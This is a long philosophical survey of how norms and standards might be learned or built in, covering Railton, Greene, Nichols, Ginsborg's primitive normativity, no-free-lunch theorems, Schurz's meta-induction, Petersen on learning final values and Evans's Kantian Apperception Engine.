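Railton (2021), in *Normative Guidance, Evaluative Guidance, and Skill*, objects that a control model cannot contain a standard. The model represents what would happen if a biker braked or leaned, so it is at fault when its predictions are false, whereas when a ride falls short of a standard, the fault is in the ride. Suppose critics have called the biker too careful, and she decides to ride as wildly as she can without crashing. She uses the same model, but now a smooth corner counts as a failure and a barely controlled skid as a success. Railton concludes that the standard comes from her goal. Skill depends on the ability to evaluate possible movements as better or worse in light of a goal, and he thinks this ability is more basic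 than any standard of correctness.

Railton's account also fits how people learn. An apprentice who copies a master's handaxe will never match it exactly, because her stone is different. If she could only tell a match from a failure, every attempt would be a failure and she would not know which had come closer. If one strike turns out better than she predicted, she should learn from it rather than correct it. He thinks norms acquire their influence when people adopt a standard as a goal or ideal and care about getting closer to it.

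Birch replies by predicting that a skilled biker who rides clumsily on purpose, to avoid embarrassing a friend, will still feel pressure to ride properly. If interviews showed that such riders feel no pressure, he would accept that the norm belongs to the goal. He grants that the present evidence is not enough to decide between the two views.

Even if she did feel the pressure, this might not support Birch's claim. The rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants also sticks to a pattern regardless of its current goal, and the biker's discomfort could be the same kind of habit. Her discomfort would be evidence of a norm if she regarded clumsy riding as worse *riding*. But Railton could then reply that she is comparing her riding with an ideal she has set aside for the afternoon.

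### From modelling people to judging them

Railton thinks moral judgement develops from the same ability to model and evaluate. He lists features that most moral theories attribute to moral judgement, without first trying to establish which theory is true: it is impartial, general, consistent and independent of special authority, it guides thought and action, and it treats harm and benefit to others as important in themselves. He then argues that children tend to acquire judgements with these features as they learn to predict people.

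Suppose an adult always gives one child the biggest slice of cake. She benefits, but she still needs to know that he plays favourites, because his favourite may change. She has to represent his character independently of her own position, just as a map of a maze does not depend on where the rat is standing. She will also predict people better if she represents what *they* want and feel, rather than what she would feel in their place.

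In his reply to Birch, Railton cites evidence that children do not simply absorb the rules that adults enforce. At three or four, they often follow an arbitrary but harmless rule from an adult in authority. They often resist a harmful rule, even though the adult disapproves and nobody has taught them to resist. When asked why, they talk about preventing harm or unfairness. This is difficult to explain if adult approval is the only feedback that shapes their judgements, but it does not show that their concern about harm is learned rather than innate.

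The argument from prediction also has a gap, because a swindler may predict his victims' feelings extremely well without caring about them. Railton recognises that he needs evidence of concern as well as understanding. He points to infants of nine or ten months, whose response to another person's distress is shifting from becoming upset themselves towards concern for that person, though he says that nobody yet knows the mechanisms behind such early responses. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, adds that manipulative people can exploit a community that shares knowledge, but that exploiting such a community is different from building and sustaining one. This gives a community a reason to want members who care about one another, but it doesn't give the swindler a reason to start caring. So the need to predict people may explain how children come to an impartial view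 of others' interests, but their concern for those interests seems to need empathy too.

In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) uses the idea of learned models to defend intuition. He argues that the feelings behind moral intuitions come from a flexible learning system, whereas many psychologists had described these intuitions as fast, automatic reactions. In his example, which Greene retells, a defence lawyer has presented overwhelming evidence but senses that she is not reaching the jury. She cannot fully explain the feeling, but it grows until she drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins.

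The lawyer's usual style had served her well, so if she had relied on that style's stored value, she would probably have kept to it. Her feeling drew on years of experience and on what was happening in the courtroom, and she would presumably not have had it with a friendlier jury. An intuition can be responsive to reasons in the sense that it changes with the considerations for or against an action, even if the person cannot yet say what those considerations are.

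Railton applies the same idea to a story that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt made famous. A brother and sister have sex once, using contraception, and no harm comes of it. Most people condemn them and then struggle to say why, which Haidt called "moral dumbfounding". Railton answers that the siblings took a reckless risk with their relationship, even though it turned out well. People may be responding to that risk even when they cannot name it.

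### Good data and a good trainer

Greene accepts most of Railton's account of learning but doubts that it should make people trust their moral intuitions. He thinks good intuitions require good data and a good trainer. The data are the cases a person learns from, and they must represent the ones she will later have to judge. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean, but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. The trainer is whatever supplies the feedback, and it must reward what we value.

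Greene's main worry about the examples that philosophers use is bad data. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can hit a switch to turn it towards one person instead. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. People in many cultures judge the pushing to be worse, although very few can give a coherent justification for the difference. Greene thinks people have learned to feel horror at pushing someone because violence of this sort normally does harm. The horror stays the same in the story, where pushing the man would save five people and kill one, and people can overrule the feeling but can't get rid of it.

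This explanation is strongest if the horror is a stored value, like the one that keeps a well-fed rat pressing the lever. Greene concedes that some intuitions may come from unconscious models instead, but he expects these to be similarly rigid. For example, if it suddenly became desirable to use a different grammar, the new sentences would still sound wrong to us even though we knew they were right.

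Bad training matters more when groups disagree. A girl who grows up in the town that shuns bakers for selling to foreigners has plenty of data and may learn from it perfectly. But more experience of the same kind will only strengthen her feeling that such sales are wrong.

Having a model does not guarantee that the girl will do better. Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it cannot detect. The poison will kill the rat whether or not it has a map of the maze. But if a model-based rat could understand English, someone could warn it about the poison, because it already represents the consequences of its actions. Similarly, someone could tell the girl what happens to foreigners who cannot buy bread.

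*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* takes the objection further, arguing that even if moral intuitions come from a sophisticated and rational learning process, philosophers who rely on them in an argument still have to give reasons to trust them. This seems right, and Railton himself said that intuitions can be only as informative as the sensitivities, experience and concepts behind them. The lawyer had years of courtroom practice and could see whether she won, but few people have had comparable practice with the situations described in trolley problems.

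However, Greene's test can only show whether an intuition serves someone's values, not whether those values are right. He counts training as good when it matches the values that "we" hold, whoever "we" are. By the town's values, the girl who learned to disapprove of selling to foreigners was trained very well.

### Inferring a rule from its violations

Much of what people learn about morals consists of rules, and they seem to know more about these rules than anyone has told them. A child who learns not to steal, for example, does not usually conclude that she must also prevent every theft. Some theorists explain distinctions like this one, between not doing something and preventing it, by an innate moral grammar modelled on Noam Chomsky's account of language. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that people could infer these distinctions from examples,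 using a principle that also helps explain how they learn words.

Suppose a child sees her parents scold people three times, each time for making a mess in the kitchen. One possible rule forbids *making* a mess and covers four kinds of act, such as spilling milk or walking in with muddy boots. A broader rule also forbids *leaving* a mess somebody else made, and covers ten kinds in all. Both rules forbid everything she has seen people scolded for.

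If each scolding is equally likely to be for any kind of act that the rule forbids, the probability of those three violations is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule. Under the broad rule it is (1/10)³, or 1 in 1,000. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by

(10/4)³ = 15.625,

or about 15.6 to 1. This is the *size principle*. If the broad rule were in force, it would be a surprising coincidence that nobody got a scolding for leaving a mess. A child who began by thinking the two rules equally likely should now be about 94 per cent confident in the narrow one. If she began by thinking the broad rule five times as likely, she should still prefer the narrow rule, but only by about 3 to 1.

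*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the research, describes how Nichols and his colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They showed people sample violations in which someone's action caused a certain kind of outcome, then asked about new cases. People extended the rule to other actions that caused such outcomes, but not to cases in which someone failed to prevent one.

A single violation was enough to produce this result, which the size principle alone would not predict. In the kitchen example, one scolding would favour the narrow rule by only 2.5 to 1. One explanation is that people have an innate bias towards rules about what they do. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose instead that people have learned an *overhypothesis*, a generalisation about what rules are usually like. Most of the rules they have met forbid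 causing an outcome but not allowing it, so they expect the next rule to do the same. If the bias is learned in this way, it should be weaker or even reversed in someone who grows up with many rules against allowing things to happen, which an innate bias would not predict.

The calculation depends on how the child got her examples. If her parents object just as much to leaving a mess but rarely catch anyone doing it, the scoldings are a biased sample and she will infer the wrong rule. The calculation also depends on which rules she considers. A rule that forbids only the three kinds of act she has seen punished is narrower than the four-act rule, and the size principle favours it by (4/3)³, or about 2.4 to 1. To infer the four-act rule, she must already think the narrower one unlikely, for the same sort of reason that people dismiss quaddition.

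Nichols's *Rational rules* extends the approach to other features of moral systems, including a principle of liberty. Defenders of innate moral grammar object that children also master much more complicated principles, such as those that excuse people who act under duress or by mistake. Statistical learning would have to explain these too, but it is harder to see what small set of rival rules a child would be comparing.

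Nichols's learner draws rational inferences from the evidence, but when the girl in the town infers its rule this way, she learns only what the rule is. People seem to go further and ask whether a moral claim is true for everyone. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols report several experiments in which people treated consensus as evidence that a claim is universally true. This implies that they distinguish truth from agreement. But it also means that a girl who has met only people who agree that foreigners should be turned away may reasonably conclude from this that everyone everywhere ought to turn them away.

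### Norms that sanctions sustain

The accounts so far start with the learner's own goals or with rules she observes. The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks that norms were social from the start. In *Norms Require Not Just Technical Skill and Social Learning, but Real Cooperation* (2021), he points out that chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and listen to the sound to judge whether a nut is ready. They have a complex skill and a goal, but in his view no norms. Early humans had to find food together, and he argues that partners came to share an idea of how anyone in a given role must act. Birch thinks cooperation requires less than this. In a jazz band, the saxophonist has to listen and respond to the drummer, but she doesn't need to know what excellent drumming involves.

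Joel Leibo and colleagues, in *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), give sanctions a more central place. They start from the fact that people behave differently with friends, with family and at the office. On their theory, a person decides what to do by answering three questions, usually without much thought: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? She answers by completing a pattern from her experience, rather than by calculating which action will bring the most reward. Other people's approval and disapproval help form these patterns. A norm exists where a community conventionally encourages some behaviour or discourages the alternatives, and competence, in the narrower sense, means fitting one's behaviour to such norms.

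This theory accounts well for arbitrary norms, such as what to wear to a funeral, and for how norms differ between settings and change over time. It can also explain why the honest baker gives full weight when nobody is watching. He may do so without expecting to gain, because that is what a baker like him does. His customers' past reactions helped to make him that kind of baker, but he doesn't need to think about them each time he weighs a loaf.

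The same process would make the baker turn foreigners away if his town had always expected it. Tomasello acknowledges a related objection to his own view, that a group's preferences are only its members' preferences added together. He replies that people identify with the group as an ideal, a set of practices for "anyone who would be one of us". A baker with such an ideal could criticise his neighbours for failing to live up to it. But if the ideal itself excludes foreigners, he needs some other ground for saying the town is wrong.

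## A middle view: a sense of what fits that comes before any rule

The craftsman who feels that a strike was bad and the baker who gives full weight both take one way of acting to be right. Hannah Ginsborg's account of this attitude lies between the Kantian and learning-based accounts. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, she argues that a person can take a response to be appropriate before grasping any rule that makes it so. Ginsborg calls this *primitive normativity* and uses it to explain what it is to mean addition by "plus".

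### The child who says 42

Suppose a child can recite the numerals into the hundreds and has just learned to count by twos. After 40 she says 42, and somebody asks why she didn't say 43. If she learned by adding, she can answer that she was adding two, and that 40 plus 2 is 42. But she may have learned by joining in when other people said "2, 4, 6, 8". In that case she might not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?", or know what saying 42 after 40 has in common with saying 40 after 38. Ginsborg thinks she could still be surprised by the suggestion that she say 43, and insist that 42 comes next.

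Another child, who is still learning the word "green", copies an adult who is putting green things in a box. She adds a green spoon and leaves out a blue one, and she takes the green spoon to belong there. She can't be relying on the rule that green things go in the box, because grasping that rule requires the concept *green*, which she is still acquiring.

A parrot can learn to say "green" when it sees green things. Its training explains part of this, but if all the training objects were also opaque and inedible, the training alone does not explain why the parrot then calls a green apple "green". The rest of the explanation is that parrots naturally generalise in that way. Ginsborg likewise explains the child's answer of 42 by her training and her natural tendency to continue from it in that way. A child with a different nature might have had the same lessons and said 43. Unlike the parrot,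 the normal child also takes what she says to be appropriate.

Ginsborg admits that she cannot definitively rule out that the child merely enjoys the adult's approval, or that the child grasps the rule but can't put it into words. But she thinks both alternatives make it hard to see how sorting helps anyone acquire a concept. If sorting were only a disposition like the parrot's, getting better at it would not obviously bring the child any closer to the concept. And if the child needed the concept *green* before she could sort by colour, she could not get the concept by sorting. A child who takes the green things to belong together, by contrast, has at least begun to see that they share something.

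This order of learning is also Ginsborg's answer to McDowell, who left it unclear how training leads to understanding. Wittgenstein describes a pupil who writes the even numbers correctly up to 1000 and then continues with 1004 and 1008, believing he is going on as before. McDowell assumes that a normal pupil who writes 1002 is applying a rule she already understands. Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, objects that Wittgenstein is describing someone who is still learning. Earlier in the story, the pupil learns to copy single numerals and write them in order, before anyone introduces an expression such as "+1". Wittgenstein also mentions a game in which one person claps whenever another does, which Ginsborg thinks a one-year-old could learn. She concludes that people come to grasp rules by learning to go on in such activities.

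### Meaning addition without starting from the rule

Ginsborg denies Kripke's assumption that the bookkeeper's confidence in answering 125 must rest on knowing that she meant addition. The bookkeeper has said 5 for 2 plus 3 and 12 for 7 plus 5. She can claim that 125 is the appropriate way to go on from answers like these, whatever she meant by them, so the suggestion that she meant quaddition does not undermine her claim.

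Ginsborg then uses the claim to explain what it is to mean addition. A person means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to answer "plus" questions with the sum and, in giving each answer, takes it to be appropriate given how she has used the word before. The disposition explains why she says 125, and it extends to sums she has never met. Kripke had objected that a disposition settles only what she *will* say. Nobody thinks a sample of salt has made a mistake if it fails to dissolve in water. But if the bookkeeper forgets to carry and says 115, she has failed to give the answer she was disposed to regard as appropriate, and Ginsborg thinks this is enough to make 115 a mistake.

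On this account, a child who can reliably count by twos is following the add-two rule, even though she never consulted it. She is doing more than conforming to it, because she takes each number to be the one she ought to say.

Ginsborg distinguishes between an answer that fits past use and one that is correct. Suppose the sceptic is right and the bookkeeper now means quaddition without realising it. Then 5 is the correct answer given what she means, but 125 is still the answer that fits her earlier ones. The child who says 42 need not think that another child who says 43 has made a mistake, because the other child may be saying a number at random. Calling 43 a mistake requires a further assumption, such as that the other child is also counting by twos. Ginsborg needs this distinction because she wants to use fit to explain how answers can be correct or incorrect, which would be circular if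 "fits" already meant "is correct".

### Beauty without a concept

The idea comes from Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790). In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, judgement applies rules that the understanding already has, as when a physician applies what he knows about measles. In the later book, Kant argues that judgement can also work where no such rule is available, with judgements of beauty as his main example.

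Ginsborg (2020), in *Aesthetic Normativity and Knowing How To Go On*, illustrates this with whisky and a cherry tree. Someone who likes peaty whisky can accept that other people don't, but someone who finds a flowering cherry tree beautiful thinks everyone ought to share her pleasure. She thinks this even though no test would prove her right, and she could not have learned that the tree is beautiful from someone else's report. Kant compares her to a person who sees a drop of water moving inside a rock crystal and demands that others see it too. People can settle a disagreement about the drop by cracking the crystal open, but they have no similar way to settle one about the tree.

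Kant's explanation is that beauty sets imagination and understanding in a "free play" that is also a condition of knowing anything. Critics reply that every object people can know should then seem beautiful. Ginsborg avoids this problem by claiming only that a child who objects when someone puts a spotted toy dog with the cats, like the admirer of the tree, takes a response to be called for without basing this on a concept. The child need not enjoy the look of the dog. As Ginsborg reads him, Kant thought that people could not acquire concepts at all without this ability.

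### Does the child need concepts already?

Taking 42 to be appropriate seems to involve the thought "this is appropriate", and Kripke's sceptic doubts that anyone's thoughts have a definite content. Ginsborg accepts that the child must have some notion of fit, but replies that this notion is a special case because, unlike grasping *green*, having it does not seem to depend on being able to go on from past uses of a word. She therefore calls her account only partly reductive. It explains what people mean by their words using dispositions and one attitude, which it leaves unexplained. This is more informative than treating the fact that someone means addition as basic, but anyone who hoped to naturalise norms will feel that the hardest part is still unexplained.

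Thornton (2021), in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, argues that Ginsborg's account faces a dilemma. If the child has no conception of what she is doing, she isn't trying to do anything she could fail at, and it is unclear how she differs from the parrot. Thornton prefers to give her a *local conception*, which she can express by showing what belongs with what in the cases she knows. But this is already a conception of a rule, so the sceptic can ask which rule it is, and Ginsborg loses her new reply to Kripke.

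Ginsborg could answer that the child is trying to say what comes next and can fail at this without having any particular rule in mind. The dispute is then about whether there is a fact about what comes next apart from any rule. A child who says 43 may be just as certain as the child who says 42. Ginsborg says that 42 fits and 43 does not, and that our intuition about this outweighs the theoretical thought that the two children are in the same position. She compares this to the philosopher Bernard Williams's view that people need not give up their basic ethical principles just because no neutral argument could refute a rival outlook.

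A child might continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 30, 32, 126 and 128. All eight numbers are neighbours of 3, 7, 31 and 127, the first four primes that are one less than a power of two. Ginsborg thinks that this child owes us an explanation and a child who says 10 does not, even though the first child is following a good rule and is probably a mathematical genius.

Kant's objection to implanted dispositions seems to apply here. If 42 strikes people as fitting because of how humans naturally respond to training, they may be entitled to say only that they can't help finding it fitting. Ginsborg insists that they are entitled to say more. If her account of rules is right, nobody can justify anything by a rule without relying on such intuitions. But her argument is open to the objection Stroud made to Kant, that it may show that people have to trust their sense of fit without showing that 42 really fits.

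### What makes an answer wrong?

Verheggen's main objection is that the account does not explain how words come to have conditions of correct application at all. Ginsborg's notion of fit contrasts only with the absence of fit, whereas someone who understands "plus" has to grasp the difference between correct and incorrect uses. Verheggen also thinks that crediting the child but not the parrot with an awareness of fit comes close to saying that the child understands because she is able to understand. She agrees that normative attitudes are essential to meaning, but thinks they must concern meaning from the start, so that speakers need at least an inarticulate awareness that their words have conditions of correct use.

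In Ginsborg's account, the disposition to give sums picks out 125 as the right answer, and the sense of fit is supposed to make any other answer count as an error. Her account therefore has the same problems with finitude and error as dispositionalism. The sense of fit does not remove them, since a habitual mistake may feel as fitting as the right answer. Ginsborg assumes that dispositionalists can deal with both problems, perhaps by appealing to ideal conditions. Miller (2019) argues in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* that her response to the problem of finitude is inadequate.

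*Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* raises three problems about the past use that an answer is supposed to fit. First, this use includes what a person has heard from parents and teachers, and the 2024 chapter points out that nobody remembers more than a fraction of it. Second, no two people have the same history with "plus", yet all of them should say 125. Third, real histories contain mistakes. A child may have counted 12, 14, 15, 16 on her way to 40, and it is unclear what fits that series unless we first discount 15 as a mistake, which seems to bring back the rule.

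The difference between histories seems the least serious of these problems, because the same next answer can fit many different sets of sums. Memory is a problem if the bookkeeper has to consult her past answers, but less so if those answers need only have shaped her sense of what fits. Ginsborg might say that the slip, 15, did not fit the numbers before it, and one can notice this without naming a rule. That works for an occasional slip, but if half the series were irregular, it is doubtful that anything would strike people as the next number.

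Even if all of this could be settled, Ginsborg's account would still have to explain how a person with normative competence gives the right answer because it is right. In her account, the child says 42 because of a natural disposition, and takes 42 to be appropriate because she is disposed to say it. Miller objects that Ginsborg wrongly rejects the idea that a speaker's understanding guides her use of words. Ginsborg replies to such critics that one can state Kripke's point about normativity without assuming this guidance. Her reply may save her answer to Kripke, but it leaves that part of competence unexplained.

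The sense of fit could still guide corrections. A child who takes the blue spoon out of the green box may do so because it doesn't belong there. Ginsborg cites a child of two and a half who was given mismatched blocks and told the tester "No belongs this way".

### Words that come with a rule

The account is most convincing for people who cannot explain what they are doing. Suppose the bookkeeper invents a sign, ∗, and stipulates that it means quaddition. She will answer 5 to 68 ∗ 57 because of her stipulation, and she may not feel that 5 fits her earlier answers. Ginsborg accepts that this is a different kind of meaning and limits her account to words that people can learn the way children learn their first language.

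This limit makes it harder to say what the sense of fit contributes when an adult uses an ordinary word. When the bookkeeper adds two seven-digit numbers, she probably has no sense that the total fits. She trusts it because she followed the procedure. Ginsborg could say that each small step, such as carrying a one, still feels appropriate. But if she lost this feeling and kept adding carefully by the rule, most people would say the bookkeeper still meant addition.

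Haddock (2011), in *Meaning, Justification, and 'Primitive Normativity'*, also questions whether Ginsborg avoids Kripke's regress and makes sense of the normativity of meaning. *Concepts, Normativity, and Self-Knowledge* argues that two of her core claims fail a test that any account of concepts in terms of norms must pass, and concludes that she offers no escape from Kripke's dilemma. Rump, in *Husserlian Phenomenology, Rule-following, and Primitive Normativity*, is more sympathetic and uses Edmund Husserl's remarks on meaning and rules to sketch a solution inspired by hers.

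### First words and other animals

Thornton thinks a local conception could help explain how children learn their first language, even if it does not answer Kripke. He has in mind an argument by Jerry Fodor that nobody can learn a concept. Fodor says learning is a rational process, and the only plausible process is forming and testing hypotheses. To learn *green*, a child would have to test the hypothesis that it applies to green things, but she could not consider this hypothesis without already having the concept.

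Thornton replies that the child can start with something less than the adult concept. Perhaps she can sort brightly coloured toys but does not know what to do with very dark greens or clear green glass. When she hears other people say "green", she can test whether they are using the word for the things she already groups together, and then extend her grouping to match theirs. The learning is not circular, because she ends up with a different conception from the one she started with. Thornton admits that this is only part of an explanation, because even the child's limited starting conception already belongs to the space of reasons and so can't explain how she first enters it.

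Kristin Andrews extends the idea to animals in a blog post, *Naïve normativity*. She suspects that a child's ability to sort blocks grows out of an earlier sense of belonging with some individuals rather than others. Goslings that saw the biologist Konrad Lorenz first after hatching followed him as if they belonged with him. *Naïve normativity* adds to Ginsborg's notion a distinction between one's own group and outsiders, and so a sense of "how we do things around here". Andrews thinks this sense may help animals anticipate one another. When a companion could respond to a situation in several ways, an animal can't predict the response from the situation alone, but it might expect the companion to do what members of the group are supposed to do.

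The goslings are weak evidence for this, because they may have been calm near Lorenz and upset without him only because they wanted him close. Andrews herself says they would meet Ginsborg's conditions only if they also had the appropriate kind of awareness. She mentions other apes that protest against infanticide. An ape with no stake in the infant would be a better case than a gosling, since its protest would be harder to explain as frustration at losing something it wanted. But it might still be reacting to the infant's distress, without sensing that the attacker had done something apes in its group do not do.

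## How much structure a learner needs before feedback can teach it

In Ginsborg's example, a child says 42 after 40 because children naturally continue that way from their lessons. Hume's account of custom relies on an inborn tendency to expect like effects from like causes, and the child who worked out the kitchen rule from three scoldings needed some possible rules to choose between. So even the theories that attribute the most to learning assume the learner starts with something. They differ from Kant's on how much the learner needs at the start and of what kind, and mathematics settles a small part of that disagreement.

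### Eight kinds of oatmeal

In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. Before trying it, she can check whether it is hot or cold, whether it is bright or dull in colour, and whether it smells. These three yes-or-no features make eight kinds of bowl. Suppose she has tried six of them. She disliked all four cold kinds and liked both hot, dull kinds, but she has never tried a hot, bright bowl, with or without a smell.

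Her six breakfasts have ruled out 252 of the 256 ways of dividing the eight kinds into tasty and not tasty. In the four that remain, both untried kinds are tasty, or neither is, or only the one that smells is, or only the one that doesn't. Nothing she has eaten gives her a reason to prefer one of these four to another. Whatever she guesses, she will be right about both kinds in one case, about one kind in two cases, and about neither in the last. Her average score over the four is 50 per cent, the same as she would expect from tossing a coin.

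In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this result, known as *no-free-lunch theorems*. If each case in a finite set has one of two labels, and every way of labelling the set is equally likely, then every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on the cases outside its sample. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, so choosing the method that did best on a trial set has no more formal justification than choosing the one that did worst.

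The conclusion depends heavily on treating all four completions as equally likely, which already assumes that the six bowls provide no information about the other two. Critics quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald say this describes a random universe "in which learning is impossible", so it is no surprise that all methods do equally badly there. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers a different assumption must justify it, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he must also justify his own.

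They keep a weaker claim, which needs no averaging, that any algorithm that takes in only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well.

In the oatmeal example, what the woman learns from her six breakfasts depends on her bias. If she considers only rules based on a single feature, the only one that fits her data is that hot oatmeal is tasty, so she will expect to like the bright bowls. If she considers only rules that require two features together, the only one that fits is that oatmeal must be hot and dull to be tasty, so she will expect to dislike them.

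### Justified, given a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that many standard methods are misdescribed as taking in only data. They take two inputs, data and a *model*, such as the set of rules worth considering. One common method tries every rule in the set on the data and keeps the rule with the fewest errors. Suppose the set contains N rules and the learner has n examples, drawn independently from the same source. The error rate of the rule it keeps will then exceed that of the best rule in the set, on average, by no more than

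√(ln N / 2n).

With 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples, this comes to about 6 percentage points, and with a million rules it is still only about 8. A learner that kept the rule with the most errors would approach the worst rule in the set just as surely. So keeping the rule with the fewest errors is better than keeping the one with the most, whichever set of rules the two methods share, and one can prove this without assuming that the world is learnable in general.

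The proof doesn't show that the best rule in the set is any good. The woman may have left out the feature that matters, such as who cooked the oatmeal. She could defend her choice of features by pointing to earlier breakfasts, but what she learned from those depended on earlier assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this leads to a regress, and that following it back leads from machine learning to Hume's original problem.

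The philosopher Gerhard Schurz tries to do better in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). Suppose ten people forecast the chance of rain every day. Some use weather records and one uses her dreams. An eleventh person, who knows nothing about weather, announces an average of the ten forecasts each day, giving more weight to those who have done better so far. Mathematicians have proved that with the right weights and a suitable way of scoring forecasts, her average loss will exceed that of the best of the ten by at most √(ln m / 2n), where m is the number of forecasters and n is the number of days, fixed in advance. For ten forecasters and 1,000 days, this is about 0.034, where losses range from 0 to 1. The guarantee holds for every possible sequence of wet and dry days, even one chosen to make her fail.

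This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems, which are about how two methods compare across all possible worlds, because Schurz compares a method with its rivals in the same world. If the rain is random, the eleventh forecaster will do badly, but so will everyone she listens to. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) notes that the theorems apply to only some aspects of learning from labelled examples.

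Schurz's argument has two steps. The proof gives a reason, independent of experience, to follow whichever available methods have done best. Experience then shows that scientific induction has done better than dreams and oracles, so we should follow scientific induction. Neither step assumes that the future will resemble the past. The argument therefore supplies a reason Hume lacked for letting the habit with the better record overrule the other one. But the proof guarantees only that the forecaster will not do much worse than the best of her ten sources. If all ten are poor, her forecasts may be poor too, so the list of sources now plays the role that the model did. The guarantee also covers only her total over many days, so tomorrow's forecast may still be bad.

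### Who keeps the score?

Schurz's forecaster also needs someone to score the forecasts, and she does not learn what a good score is from the scores themselves. Similarly, a rat pressing a lever does not learn from rewards what counts as a reward. The rule V + a(r − V) changes V, the value the rat expects, but not r, the reward it receives. Food counts as a reward before the rat has pressed anything. A click that regularly comes before food can become attractive too, but only because food follows it.

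Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It came to value its queen more than its knights, but it would sacrifice the queen whenever that led to a win. The queen had *instrumental* value for AlphaZero, while winning was a *final* value, which it sought for its own sake and had not learned from its games.

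There is a general argument that no system could learn its final values. To learn is to change because feedback shows how far one is from some standard. If a blow to the head changes what someone wants, she has not learned anything, even if the change is for the better. A creature could therefore learn a new goal only by measuring the old one against a further standard, which would have been its final goal all along. Petersen traces this reasoning to Aristotle and Hume. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies it to reinforcement learning, where the learner gets better at estimating what leads to reward while the reward function stays fixed.

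One reply is that a final goal can be vague. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. It can change its mind about what the envelope contains without changing its goal. Petersen thinks people are often in this position. Dickens's Scrooge starts out wanting to hoard money and ends up wanting to spread good cheer. We can say he learned a new final value, or that he always wanted to be happy and found out he was wrong about happiness. Petersen is willing to count either as learning, because Scrooge has made an obscure goal more definite.

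The agent still needs a basis for judging which way of making its goal definite is better. Petersen suggests that this basis is overall coherence among its beliefs and desires, rather than any single one of them. A person who cannot reach some grapes may look for a ladder or may stop wanting the grapes, depending on which fits best with everything else she believes and wants. People settle conflicts among their beliefs the same way. Someone who sees a tiny flying elephant may doubt her eyes, or may revise her views about elephants if she is visiting a genetics laboratory. But Petersen concedes that overall coherence could then be called the agent's real final goal, one that it never learned. Coherence also cannot be all the agent wants, because there have to be some desires, such as for food, to make coherent.

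So he proposes to start a learner with many simple goals and let it work out what they have in common. He models this on a decision that Howard Raiffa, an expert on decision theory, had to make between posts at Harvard and Columbia. In Petersen's simplified version, Harvard scores 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia scores 5, 6 and 9. If the scores are added without weights, Columbia wins by 20 to 19. If research, comfort and culture are given weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. People agonise over such choices because they think one answer would really be better for them, and Petersen infers that the simple values point towards some further value, such as happiness, that they have only partly grasped. This plausibly describes the agonising, but a sceptic could say that Raiffa was finding out which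 weights he preferred, and that no correct weights existed beforehand.

A learner that can revise its goals can also succeed easily by adopting goals it already meets. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. For example, a bookkeeper who always decided that "plus" required whatever answer she had just given would never make a mistake.

The argument about final values seems right that feedback can count as success or failure only by a standard already in place, but that standard can still have a natural origin. Natural selection made food rewarding to rats, and programmers specified what counts as a win for AlphaZero. People can also acquire final values in ways that Petersen's definition doesn't count as learning. A miser may start by wanting money for what it buys and end by wanting it for itself, without ever measuring the new goal against anything. The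 honest baker is a harder case for the naturalist. He regards giving full weight as *right*, not merely as something he has come to want, and none of these origins explains the difference.

### Kant's conditions as a computer program

If every learner needs a bias, one option is the structure Kant thought the mind brings to experience. In *The Apperception Engine*, Evans (2022) reads the first half of the *Critique of Pure Reason* as a specification for a machine that makes sense of sensory input. Many systems learn by predicting their next input, but Evans thinks this is only part of making sense of it. For Kant, one must also take the input to represent a world of lasting objects whose properties change according to general laws.

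The program receives a sequence of sensor readings and searches for a theory, written as explicit logical rules, that would produce them. *Making Sense of Sensory Input* (2021), which Evans wrote with José Hernández-Orallo and other colleagues, requires every theory to meet four conditions of unity:

1. Relations link all the objects, directly or through other objects, so that they belong to one space.
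2. Every concept belongs to a set of alternatives that exclude one another, as "on" excludes "off".
3. At each moment, the whole state of the world respects these exclusions.
4. Each state follows from the one before it by causal rules, and whatever the rules do not change stays as it was.

Among the theories that meet these conditions and fit the readings, the program looks for the simplest.

Suppose a light sensor keeps repeating the readings "on", "off", "off". No law about "on" and "off" alone will produce this sequence, because "off" is sometimes followed by "off" and sometimes by "on". The program can explain the sequence by supposing that the light has a further property, which no sensor detects, with three values that follow one another in a cycle. The light is on during the first and off during the other two. A learner that only stored how often each reading followed "off" would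 find that each followed it half the time. The fourth condition rules out stopping at those frequencies, much as Kant's observer cannot judge that the ship moved without supposing that something determined the change.

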